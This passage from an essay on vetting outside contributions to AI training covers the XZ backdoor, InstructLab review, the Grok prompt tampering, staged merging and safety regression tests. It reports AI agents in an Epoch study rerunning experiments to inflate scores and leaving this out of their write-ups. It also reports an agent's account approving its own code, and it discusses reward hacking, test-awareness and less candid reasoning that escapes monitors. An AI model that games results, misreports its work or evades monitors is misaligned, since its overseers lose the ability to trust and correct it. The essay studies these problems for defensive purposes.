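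In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of Tan's patches was still waiting to be merged. Collin had already merged four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Tan might have a bigger role in future. The emails got harsher in June, when Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied that health problems limited what he could do and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. On June 29 Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

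Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The timeline cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. How much the pressure mattered is less clear. Collin had brought up a larger role for Tan before the worst of it, and he needed help, which Tan seemed to be providing.

The handover was gradual. By the end of 2022 Tan was merging changes directly. The Intercept (2024) notes that a co-maintainer could add code without anyone's approval. In March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time, and two days later arranged to receive bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds software unusual input to find crashes. In January 2024 Tan moved the project's website to a host Tan controlled. One person could now write, accept and publish a change, and handle many of the complaints about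 it.

### The release archive and the repository

Tan used that position on February 23, 2024, to add malicious code disguised as test data. Developers need damaged and unusual files to test compression software. A note in the project, written long before Tan arrived, explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no source in a more readable form, so nobody would have expected to be able to read the new ones.

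The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. A project's repository contains the source code and its full change history, so reviewers can inspect each diff. The release archive is a separate package that a maintainer prepares for others to build from. Archives usually contain some generated files that are not in the repository, so an extra file in one isn't suspicious. Tan's archive had an altered build script that activated the hidden code. That script was not in the repository, so a reviewer who read every change there would not have seen it.

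On several major Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loaded XZ's library, so the backdoor would have let its owner run commands on those systems without logging in.

Gentoo, a Linux distribution (a complete operating system built around the kernel), had crashes on the day of the release. On March 4, developers of Red Hat's distributions started seeing memory errors caused by the backdoor. Tan responded with a supposed fix and then, on March 9, with version 5.6.1, which contained a revised backdoor. New accounts urged Debian, another distribution, to adopt that version, and Debian did so on March 27.

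Andres Freund, a database developer, reported the backdoor privately the next day and publicly on March 29. He found it while investigating why remote logins on a test machine used so much processor time, not while reviewing XZ. By the time he reported it, the compromised versions had reached Debian's development branches and a beta of Fedora 40. Duo quotes an expert who said the case was so difficult because the attacker was "legitimately authorized" to publish the software.

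### Which remedies would have stopped it

Requiring a sign-off would have done little to stop the attack, because Tan could have signed. Even the kernel's requirement of a known identity might not have helped, because after more than two years of contributions "Jia Tan" was a known identity in the ordinary sense. On March 20, 2024, Collin sent the kernel developers a proposal to list Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the kernel's own XZ code. Nothing suggests that Collin acted in bad faith. Checking passports would make such an attack harder, but it would also exclude honest people who prefer pseudonyms, such as bloc97, and would not stop an attacker willing to use a real name.

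The evidence from XZ is discouraging even for a second approver, which looks like a more promising safeguard. In June 2023 an account called Hans Jansen sent two patches that created an opening the backdoor later used. Collin, the only honest person involved, read the final change closely enough to rework it, and Tan merged it. It looked like a speed improvement. In February 2024 another change disabled a security feature through a tiny typo. Collin is recorded as the committer, but he may have missed the typo, or Tan may have forged the entry. A second approver would also have found little to question in the disguised test files, and approving changes to the repository would not have covered the archive.

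Building directly from the repository would have stopped this attack, since the script that activated the backdoor was only in the archive. Arch Linux switched its XZ package to this method on March 28, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. An attacker could respond by putting the script in the repository, but then it would appear in a diff where anyone might notice it.

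Sending the warnings to someone other than Tan might also have worked. For several weeks, crashes and memory errors showed that something was wrong with the new release, and Tan was the person who explained them. A maintainer with no stake in the release would have had less reason to accept a convenient explanation, though this is a guess.

Extra people help a project only if it can give them work without also letting them publish whatever they like. XZ needed a second maintainer, and the person who took that role carried out the attack. Money and colleagues would still have made Collin harder to pressure, so it was natural to call for more support for people like him afterward.

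### InstructLab's triagers and approvers

InstructLab let the public contribute training material, but the project decided whether to use it. Contributors submitted a file of example questions and answers to teach a model a "skill", such as listing synonyms, or a piece of "knowledge" backed by documents. According to InstructLab's *Docs*, people checked the submission by hand, and a model then generated many more examples from it. If that went well, the project used the result in its next model update.

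Triagers read each contribution first. According to the project's guide, *Triaging contributions*, they could ask for changes and recommend acceptance or rejection, but they could not merge a skill. A separate group, the approvers, decided. Even a contribution that a triager wanted to reject went to the approvers with an explanation. A triager who was unsure asked the other triagers, then the approvers if still unsure. Safety-related tasks and skills always went to the approvers.

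This arrangement lets people the project doesn't yet trust very far help read pull requests. Somebody in Tan's position could have triaged pull requests for two years without gaining the power to merge one. The documents are less clear about who merges knowledge contributions. A table of steps assigns the final step to a triager, who checks the numbers after retraining before the pull request is "merged or closed".

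Contributors also filled in a checklist confirming that they had signed the DCO, credited their sources, tried the generation step, and left out personal information and forbidden topics. The form had space for the model's answer before and after fine-tuning. The forbidden topics included violence, tailored medical advice, computer code, jokes and poems. The team added the last two after receiving many of them and realising that it might be unintentionally biasing the model. A triager could not have seen this problem in a single pull request, because any one joke was harmless.

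The checklist mostly covered content that a reader could recognise as unsuitable. An automatic scan looked for personal data, abusive language and sexual material, but did not cover documents linked from knowledge contributions. Neither the form nor the guide included a check for whether harmless-looking examples might change the model's behaviour on another subject, or whether a contributor might be planting something harmful. The guide also did not define "safety task", so escalation depended on a triager recognising one, and someone poisoning the data would be unlikely to label their contribution as one.

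The reviewers also read only the contributor's handful of examples, but the model trained on the much larger set generated from them. The guide's ideas for later automation included a check that the generated instructions made sense. The guide also had no rule against triagers handling a colleague's contribution.

InstructLab archived the collection of contributed examples on September 9, 2025, making it read-only. A week earlier, it had announced that it was splitting the project into separate components for easier maintenance, with the emphasis on a toolkit for tuning models. It gave new addresses for the data-generation and training software but none for the collection. The announcement contains no complaint about the quality of contributions or the work of reviewing them, so the closure isn't evidence that the triage system failed.

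### The Grok prompt change

In May 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, briefly explained how a change had got past its reviewers. The change apparently came from an employee, not an outside contributor, and it altered the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) rather than the weights. But it tested the same safeguard, a rule that no one person may change the model's behaviour alone.

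Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That person had "circumvented" the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

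xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team to work around the clock. As VentureBeat pointed out, it did not name anyone or explain how the change had slipped through. The employee might have had permission to skip the review, or used a colleague's account, or persuaded someone to approve without looking. A lab would fix each of these differently, so other labs can learn only a limited amount from the statement.

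Three months earlier, in February, users had already found an unwanted change to Grok's prompt, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't absorbed the company's culture. xAI removed the line after people pointed it out, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working. But the public caught the change only after it was live. A sign-off record would have shown who, if anyone, approved the instruction before then.

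Publishing the prompts was also an imperfect safeguard. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt. Willison observed that the line was missing from the published history. He said xAI's manual process for updating the public copy clearly wasn't good enough and urged the company to automate it. With XZ, too, people could inspect one version while users received another.

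### What sign-off in a lab needs

An outside contributor can't answer for a change inside a lab. They may be pseudonymous, lose interest or turn out to be a fake identity, like Hans Jansen. So somebody at the lab has to take ownership, much as a kernel maintainer adds a personal Signed-off-by when passing on another developer's patch. The owner should know which models contain the contribution, receive reports of trouble, and be responsible for explaining what went wrong. This responsibility lasts as long as the lab uses anything built on the contribution, which may be years after the contributor has moved on. An owner who leaves the lab should hand the responsibility to a named successor.

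The owner will often want the contribution to succeed. Suppose a team finds an outside RL environment that raises its model's coding scores three weeks before the next release. Everyone on the team gains from adopting it, so even honest members may read an ambiguous test result generously. A second approver should therefore come from outside the team, and their pay, promotion and deadlines should not depend on the decision.

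The approver also needs independent evidence, because someone who reads only the team's own test report is mostly relying on the team's judgment of its own work. Counting the names of approvers is not enough either. In the AISI incident, an account belonging to the agent endorsed the agent's own code, and an attacker with stolen credentials can approve a change in an honest person's name.

The people who best understand an environment are often the ones who want to use it, so an approver from outside the team may need days to learn what the team already knows, and may still miss something a specialist would have caught. The team should keep doing the detailed technical review. The outside approver can then concentrate on whether the contribution could make the model more dangerous, and should have the right to demand explanations and run further tests.

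That approver must also be able to refuse. InstructLab's approvers clearly could, and Collin could in principle, but several strangers told him that every delay was his failure. A safety reviewer close to a launch date faces similar pressure, but from colleagues who sincerely believe the contribution is fine. It would help to treat no answer by the deadline as a refusal, and to require any senior manager who overrules a refusal to do so by name and write down the reasons.

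Software should block a contribution from training runs until both people have approved it. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but someone bypassed it.

A good argument against requiring two signatures is that each signer may relax because of the other. The owner assumes the safety approver will catch anything serious, while the approver assumes the owner, who knows the subject, has already checked. If something goes wrong, each can blame the other. A single person who knows nobody else will look may read more carefully than either.

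A little arithmetic shows how bad this would have to get. Suppose that one reviewer working alone catches a fraction $p$ of flaws, and that each of two reviewers catches a smaller fraction $q$ because they rely on each other. If their misses are unrelated, the pair catches $1-(1-q)^2$, which is better than $p$ as long as

$$q > 1-\sqrt{1-p}.$$

For a lone reviewer who catches half of all flaws, the threshold is about 29%, so each of the pair could become two-fifths less effective before they did worse together than one reviewer alone. But their misses are probably related, since a flaw that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for another. If both always overlooked the same flaws, the pair would catch only $q$, and any relaxation would make the review worse than having one person.

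The objection is therefore strongest when two similar people sign the same vague statement. A lab can weaken it by making them responsible for different things, as the kernel's tags do. The owner is responsible for the whole contribution, even after someone else signs. The approver is responsible for a written safety question and records how they investigated it. Two people doing different work are less likely to miss the same flaw, and if one gets through, the lab can check the record to see which of them was supposed to look for that flaw.

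Approvers could still start to approve changes without checking them properly. A lab could test for this by occasionally submitting contributions with known flaws and counting how many the approvers refuse. Unlike the Minnesota researchers, it should ask for the reviewers' consent beforehand, and it should make sure the flawed contributions can never reach a real model.

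## Staged merging, and undoing a merge

After both approvers have agreed, a lab can still stage the merge instead of putting the contribution straight into its main model. Linux kernel maintainers do this with the work of some 2,000 contributors a year.

### The stages of a Linux patch

The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes the route a patch takes. A developer posts it to a mailing list, where other developers comment. If the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel accepts it, the patch enters the subsystem tree, which is that maintainer's own copy of the code. People who know the area well look at it there. They are good at finding faults in the patch itself but less likely to notice that it clashes with somebody else's work.

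The next stage, linux-next, combines the subsystem trees into a preview of the coming kernel. One patch might change how other code must call a core function, while a patch in a different tree still calls it the old way. Each patch works alone, but building them together exposes the fault.

Every two or three months, Torvalds opens a merge window of about two weeks and pulls the maintainers' patches into the main kernel, at nearly 1,000 a day. He can't read them all. In one release of more than 9,500 patches, he chose 112 himself and trusted the maintainers for the rest. Some problems first come up during the merge window because more people are looking at the combined code.

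Torvalds then closes the window and publishes a release candidate about once a week for six to ten weeks, normally accepting only fixes. Testers can try one fixed set of changes on many machines, which exposes regressions that would never appear on the author's own computer. Developers track these regressions and often remove a patch that causes one. The stable release then reaches far more users, who find further problems. The maintainers of stable versions accept a later patch only if it fixes a significant bug and is already in the main kernel. Linux distributions also stage their releases, which helped with XZ because Freund found the backdoor before it reached their stable releases.

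The Linux kernel has a separate directory, drivers/staging, where people can try drivers (programs that operate particular pieces of hardware) that are openly marked as not ready. To be included, a driver must at least compile and come with a list of the work it still needs. Distributors are reluctant to switch these drivers on, and the kernel's maintainers eventually delete any that stop improving.

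A kernel developer who misses the merge window normally waits for the next one, which would also be a good rule for a lab team that wants to add an RL environment three weeks before a launch. Most kernel releases also ship with a handful of known regressions, because a long delay lets too many new changes pile up. That may be reasonable when an old sound card stops working, but it is much harder to defend when a model has become more willing to help with something dangerous.

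### A staged path for a model

Testers in linux-next try the same patch that users eventually run. A lab can't test a new pretraining method that way, because the full-size model doesn't exist until the expensive run is over. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) puts pretraining at more than 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. So the early stages have to use smaller models, and the lab has to judge whether their results will carry over to the full-size one.

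The path below is one way to translate the kernel's stages, not an account of what any particular lab does.

| Stage | Start when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the claimed gain | The contribution has an owner at the lab and an exact version | The gain is larger than chance would explain, against a baseline the lab tuned just as carefully |
| Small-scale run | The team has written down what it will measure and what counts as failure | The gain holds at several model sizes and no warning sign worsens with size |
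| Mid-scale run | The team has predicted the result from the small runs | The result matches, or the team has explained the difference and run the test again |
| Isolated branch of the main model | The lab has a clean checkpoint to return to | The change works alongside everything else planned for the model, and safety tests show no regression |
| Internal use | The safety approver has accepted this exact checkpoint, and staff run it with limited permissions | Staff have used it an agreed number of times without an unexplained serious incident |
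| Limited release | The lab has rehearsed switching users back to the old model | Serious incidents are no more common than with the old model |
| Full release | Both signers have seen the evidence from every earlier stage and approved again | The lab replaces the model, or withdraws it because of a serious regression |

The isolated branch serves the same purpose as linux-next. The lab takes a copy of its current model and trains it with the new contribution and the other changes it plans to make. This works well for a dataset or an environment that enters late in training, but poorly for a new optimiser, which shapes the model from the first step. The first full-size trial of an optimiser may have to be the real run.

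The last three stages differ mainly in how many people use the model. Suppose 1,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day with it for two weeks, or 280,000 conversations in total. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has only about a 24% chance of appearing at all. After a full release with 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day. The lab should base the length of the internal trial on the rarest failure it needs to catch and, if that trial would be impractically long, search for the failure deliberately.

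Internal use is also riskier for a model than for a kernel. A faulty kernel release candidate may crash a tester's computer or lose some files, but a capable model working as an agent inside a lab may have access to the lab's code and training systems. Some of the worst failures could happen before any customer sees the model, so the table includes safety approval before internal use as well as before release.

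A lab that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, but it can't withdraw published weights because other people keep their copies. Publishing the weights is therefore the last stage for an open model, even if few people download them at first.

### Claims that don't replicate

Research on optimisers shows why the first step is to reproduce a contribution's claimed gain. Wen and colleagues list many new optimisers whose developers reported training twice as fast as with AdamW, the long-standing default, and one whose developers reported training three times as fast. Wen and colleagues then tuned ten optimisers and AdamW with equal care, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, measured by the amount of text needed to reach a given result. At 1.2 billion weights, the best was about 1.1 times as fast.

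Much of the difference came from weak baselines. For a model of about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A researcher who compared a carefully tuned new optimiser with the untuned recipe could have reported a twofold gain in good faith, even if the new optimiser was no better than AdamW. Comparing optimisers before training ends can also mislead. Wen and colleagues found that two optimisers could swap places during the final period of training, when the steps normally get smaller.

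Chance is the other common problem, because two runs of the same method give slightly different results if they start from different random numbers. Anyone who repeats a useless method often enough will get a lucky run. To prevent this, results in an optimiser contest described by Prime Intellect, a company that builds open tools for training models, must exceed the variation expected from chance. *Record submissions*, the rules for a training contest run by OpenAI, requires an improvement of at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error) over the current leader and enough run logs to show that chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time.

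That threshold works only if entrants report their failed attempts. In 20 tries, a method that does nothing has about an 18% chance ($1-0.99^{20}$) of passing a 1% test at least once. A lab should ask for the complete list of runs and then do its own runs with new random numbers.

AI agents have made the problem more pressing, since they can produce a method, the code and a confident write-up with little human effort. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI, which gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training method better than a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

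Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower. When Epoch compared results at similar running times and excluded the inflated part, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical runs and kept the better scores, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both also described their mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

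Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of the method and didn't mention where the idea came from. Epoch has tested only one human invention so far, so the percentages are weak evidence of how agents would do on others. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more cases, in which agents completed the engineering for unpublished research projects but the original researchers rejected the results.

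The write-ups are the more useful warning for a reviewer, because most of their sentences were true and a careful reader could have approved them. Epoch found the problem by reading the transcripts and checking the results. A lab that receives a method from an agent, its own or somebody else's, should want the transcript too, but fresh runs are a better defence because they work even if the transcript is misleading.

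### Muon, from a speedrun to a trillion weights

The optimiser Muon went through most of the early stages in public. An optimiser starts from the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would reduce the model's error. AdamW, another optimiser, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon treats a whole table of weights as a single matrix and makes the update about equally strong in every direction the matrix can act. If an update had strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 in three directions, Muon would make all three about equal.

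Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, uses this version:

$$M_t=\mu M_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,(O_t+\lambda W_{t-1}).$$

$G_t$ is the gradient, $M_t$ is a running total that carries over part of the earlier gradients, and $O_t$ is the evened-out form of $M_t$, rescaled to match the usual size of AdamW's steps. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. The weight decay term, with $\lambda$, shrinks the weights a little at each step.

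Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-weight model to a fixed accuracy on eight GPUs as fast as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Rivals could run the code themselves and had good reason to look for mistakes. Later entrants improved the whole training recipe, and by May 2026 the record in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) was 81.2 seconds. But the contest shows only that a method works on one tiny model.

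Moonshot ran the next test on Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides part of the network into units called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot had to add the weight decay and the rescaling before Muon worked well at this size. It then reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Wen and colleagues note that this comparison covered only runs with relatively little text for the size of the model.

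There was one mild warning sign in Moonlight. A language model computes its attention scores in parts called heads. A head gives each token a query vector and a key vector, and scores a pair of tokens by

$$S_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. This score is the attention logit. The head then converts the logits into shares of attention, and a lead of 10 already gives one token about 22,000 times the share of another. If the logits grow into the hundreds, a head may attend to a single token and ignore everything else. Su (2025), in *Advancing Muon Further on its Scale-up Journey*, an account from inside Moonshot, writes that the largest logit in Moonlight rose to about 120 and then fell without any help.

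The maximum logit didn't fall at the next size. *Kimi K2*, Moonshot's 2025 technical report, describes a run with 53 billion weights, 9 billion of them active for each token, in which the maximum logit quickly passed 1,000. That level usually makes training unstable and occasionally ruins it.

Su describes several repairs that failed. Stronger weight decay controlled the logits better but made the model worse. Capping the logits after the head computed them didn't stop the underlying values from growing. Normalising the queries and keys, a common remedy elsewhere, didn't work with Moonshot's memory-saving form of attention because it never builds the full keys when the model is in use. Lowering the learning rate for the query and key weights didn't work either.

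The team eventually decided to shrink the weights directly whenever a logit got too large. The rule, called QK-Clip, looks at the largest logit $S^h_{\max}$ that head $h$ produced in the current batch and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\gamma_h=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{S^h_{\max}}\right),\qquad W_q^h\leftarrow\sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_q^h,\qquad W_k^h\leftarrow\sqrt{\gamma_h}\,W_k^h.$$

Suppose the threshold is 100 and a head's largest logit is 400. Then $\gamma_h$ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, so the rule halves the head's query weights and its key weights. On the same input, that logit becomes $0.5\times0.5\times400=100$. A head whose largest logit is 60 has $\gamma_h=1$, so the rule leaves its weights unchanged.

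An earlier version applied one factor to every head in a layer. In this example, it would have needlessly cut the neighbour's logit from 60 to 15 and shrunk it again at each later clip. Moonshot noticed this only after it began recording the maximum for each head separately and found that a few heads were causing the problem.

Moonshot's form of attention needs one more adjustment because all the heads share the part of the key that carries position, so clipping it would affect every head. The final rule leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full $\gamma_h$. If the ordinary parts contributed 300 of the 400 and the position parts contributed 100, the new logit is $0.25\times300+0.25\times100$, which is again 100.

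Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to Su, some heads' logits began to exceed 100 at around step 7,000 of about 220,000, and the rule kept taking effect until about step 70,000. After that, every head stayed below the threshold without it. *Kimi K2* shows no sudden jumps in the training loss. In tests on small models, limiting the logits to 30 did not substantially change performance.

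Staging helped here because the fault became obvious in a model with about a twentieth of K2's weights, early enough for Moonshot to try several repairs that failed. If the company had gone straight from Moonlight to K2, its best evidence would have been Moonlight's reassuring curve.

Each stage also corrected the estimate of how much Muon helps. Wen and colleagues found that its advantage shrank as models grew, but the newer *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in models of 30 and 72 billion weights. Muon also kept improving with larger batches of text when AdamW didn't, though one type of layer still trained better with AdamW. In NVIDIA's test of Kimi K2 on 256 of its chips, Muon's extra computation slowed work on the model itself by about 2%.

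### Where the Muon evidence stops

Later users of Muon found faults that depended on what they combined it with. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that used OLMo 3's normalisation, which limits the queries and keys of a whole layer together. With Muon, the logits kept growing because a few heads could become very large while the layer's total stayed within bounds. Normalising each head separately stopped the growth. A reviewer who tested the optimiser and the normalisation separately could have missed the problem.

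The repair doesn't carry over automatically either. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports on fine-tuning a finished 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The model's largest logit was already about 4,800 and stayed nearly constant during training. The model didn't have the problem, yet K2's threshold of 100 would have rescaled about 27 heads that are large by design. A lab that imports Muon from PyTorch also has to check which version it is getting, because PyTorch offers both Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of setting the step size and defaults to Jordan's.

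Training stability is an unusually favourable case for staging. The model computes its attention logits anyway, so recording their maximum takes almost no extra compute. This maximum rises before training breaks down, and a breakdown is hard to miss. Even small models can reveal the problem at high learning rates, as *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) showed, though the researchers knew which failure they were trying to reproduce.

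Some safety problems may appear without such warning. A model can't exploit a subtle flaw in a grader until it is clever enough to find it, and it can't behave differently during tests until it can recognise a test. The measured rate of either behaviour may be zero in smaller models, which leaves a lab with no trend to extrapolate. Labs also have no counterpart to QK-Clip for these problems, because nobody knows which weights to shrink to make a model more honest.

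A lab should track these abilities at every size, because they may also grow gradually, and measuring the right ingredients, such as how well a model distinguishes tests from real use, could reveal the problem in advance. But Moonlight's logits were a smooth, exact and easy measurement of the right quantity, and they still looked safe one size below the failure. A lab should expect a less exact safety measure to do worse. It should therefore treat success at small scale as permission to run the next test, and repeat the important safety tests on the full-size model even when every smaller version has passed.

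### Staging contributed environments

Open projects have begun to separate checked RL environments from unchecked ones, much as the Linux kernel does with drivers. Atropos, a framework for RL environments that Nous Research released in 2025, keeps community contributions in a separate directory. Submissions go there after a basic code review, before the project has properly tested them on its own machines. In August 2025, Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub, where anyone can publish an environment. It also keeps a collection of community environments, which people submit as pull requests and its staff review.

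This keeps the barrier low for contributors and lets users know what kind of checking to expect. But the label protects only people who act on it. Someone who installs a bad staging driver can switch it off again, but deleting a bad environment after training a model on it doesn't remove what the model learned.

A lab should therefore set its own conditions for moving an environment out of the unreviewed group. It could train a small model on the environment and have someone read the highest-scoring attempts, where cheating is most likely to show. The approval should cover one exact version, stored on the lab's own computers. A stronger model may learn to exploit the environment's grader even if the small model learned nothing bad, so someone has to read the highest-scoring attempts again at each later stage.

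### Undoing a merge

When a patch causes trouble, a kernel maintainer can revert it, which restores the old lines so the next build runs without the change. Reverting won't recover a file that the bug has already destroyed, and it's harder if later patches depend on the faulty one, but the code itself can return exactly to what it was.

Deleting a dataset doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers have only a limited ability to remove the effect of particular data after training. Further training may stop a model from showing an unwanted behaviour, but that doesn't establish that the behaviour has gone.

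A technique can also have effects on a model that remain after a lab removes the technique from its code. Su reports that a model pretrained with Muon usually fine-tunes less well with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and vice versa.

The most dependable way to undo a merge is to return to an earlier checkpoint. Storing one is easy, since a copy of K2's weights takes about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, but the lab has to repeat the training that followed it. If a lab had added a bad dataset after 10 of K2's 15.5 trillion tokens and discovered the problem at the end, it would have to repeat 5.5 trillion tokens, about 35% of pretraining, and then all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the dataset had been in the mixture from the first step, there would be no clean trained checkpoint to return to.

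This gives a lab a reason to add its least trusted data late when possible. The lab should also save a checkpoint just before adding each outside contribution and keep that checkpoint for as long as it uses the resulting model.

An adapter is much easier to remove, provided the lab keeps it separate. If the lab loads the crash-repair adapter, which sometimes deletes safety checks, alongside an unchanged base model, removing the adapter file restores the base exactly. If the lab has merged the adapter into the weights, subtracting the same numbers restores the base apart from small rounding errors. But if the lab has since trained the merged model further, that training has built on the adapter's behaviour, and subtraction no longer gives the model the lab would have had without the adapter. Subtraction also can't undo the adapter's influence on a second model that learned from the first one's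 answers.

Adapters are small, and a lab may want to add more knowledge than one can hold. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo to make much larger contributions removable. They started with a model of 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner takes a copy of the model and adds a second expert, which starts out identical to the public one. The owner then trains only the new expert and a small set of numbers that determines when the model uses it, keeping everything else frozen. Because all the owners train against the same frozen model, their experts can later work together without the owners pooling their data.

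With eight experts, the combined model had 37 billion weights and averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The operator can withdraw a dataset by removing the expert trained on it. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

In a smaller comparison with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model scored 51.5 when trained on all the data together with about twice the computing power, and 46.3 when trained on half the data with the same computing power as FlexOlmo. So a developer who may use all the data freely and has the computing power for the extra training gives up some quality for the ability to remove contributions.

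Removal is also complete only if nobody has trained the combined model in a way that lets one expert influence another. Shi and colleagues offer an optional last step that adjusts how the model chooses between experts, using public text that resembles each owner's data. This step tunes the settings for the remaining experts while the expert that is later removed is still present, so a small trace of it could survive. Skipping the step lowered the average from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems an acceptable loss for a cleaner removal.

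A frontier lab would find it harder to keep the experts separate, because it normally follows pretraining with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the whole model. It could freeze the shared parts during those stages too, or keep a copy from before the joint training and repeat that training after removing an expert. It would still have to find out which expert caused the harm. Removing an expert also would not undo what the shared model learned from harmful examples in its public training text.

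## Regression testing for safety

A lab will undo a merge only if it notices that something has gone wrong, and it usually finds out through regression tests. Test results are harder to interpret for a model than for ordinary software, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and a change that improves some answers can make others worse.

### What counts as a regression

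Torvalds introduced the Linux kernel's rule against regressions about two decades ago, after a period when developers kept adding a new bug for every two they fixed. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions* says a regression occurs when a practical use that ran fine on one kernel runs worse, or not at all, on a newer kernel with a similar configuration. Developers can make any change that doesn't cause a regression. Small losses of speed usually don't count. A 5% slowdown in a narrow speed test is unlikely to qualify unless it also shifts a broad benchmark by more than 1%.

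The rule applies even when the change itself is correct. The Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* quotes Torvalds on a change he reverted in 2019, just before a release. The change had no bug, but it improved the way the kernel read and wrote data so much that it exposed an old bug in unrelated code, and a user's upgrade failed. Torvalds regards a failing test as "a big red flag", but he decides based on whether real users complain. If nobody notices a change in behaviour, he doesn't treat it as a regression.

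People complain when a software update stops their sound card from working, but someone who asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets it won't report the failure. A lab therefore has to look for safety regressions itself.

It also has to compare rates, because a model chooses its words partly at random. One harmful answer after a change proves little if the old model would sometimes have given the same answer. A safety regression is an increase in how often, or how seriously, a model does harm after a change, under the same conditions. If the old model fails at a rate $p_{\text{old}}$ and the new one at $p_{\text{new}}$, the lab can write the first part as

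$$p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}>\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest increase it will tolerate, chosen before anyone sees the results. The kernel's "similar configuration" becomes the same prompts, tools and settings for both models.

Regression tests need to measure how serious a model's harmful answers are separately from how often it gives them. For example, a model might answer one in a hundred requests for help with a dangerous experiment, both before and after a change. If the old answers were nonsense and the new ones work, the model has become more dangerous even though it refuses just as often. A contribution that only makes the model more capable can therefore cause a safety regression.

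Improvements can also hide losses. Suppose a new dataset cuts a model's harmful answers from 2% to 1% but raises its refusals of harmless medical questions from 3% to 10%. An average over both tests would hide this trade-off, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the new model is better. Kernel developers face a similar choice when a security fix breaks something. They keep the fix in the rare cases where they can't avoid the breakage, but Torvalds insists that "not working" is a failure of security. A lab should likewise decide beforehand which losses it would accept for a safety gain, and list the behaviours that must not get worse whatever else improves.

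### Capability, safety and monitoring

The crash-repair adapter could cause three kinds of regression, and each needs different tests.

| Regression | What gets worse | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model does useful work less well | It fixes crashes but now writes worse explanations |
| Safety | The model does harm more often or more seriously | It deletes safety checks, or helps more readily with cyberattacks |
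| Monitoring | The lab can see less of what the model is doing | It deletes a check without mentioning this in its reasoning |

Labs are best prepared for capability regressions, since they already run many benchmarks and customers notice when a model gets worse at their work. Monitoring regressions are the easiest to overlook, because the model's actions may not have changed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a lab can have people or another model read it for signs of misbehaviour. If a contribution makes that reasoning less candid, any safety test that relies on it will give better results even if the model is no safer. It therefore makes sense to test for monitoring regressions before trusting the safety scores.

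### How many responses a test needs

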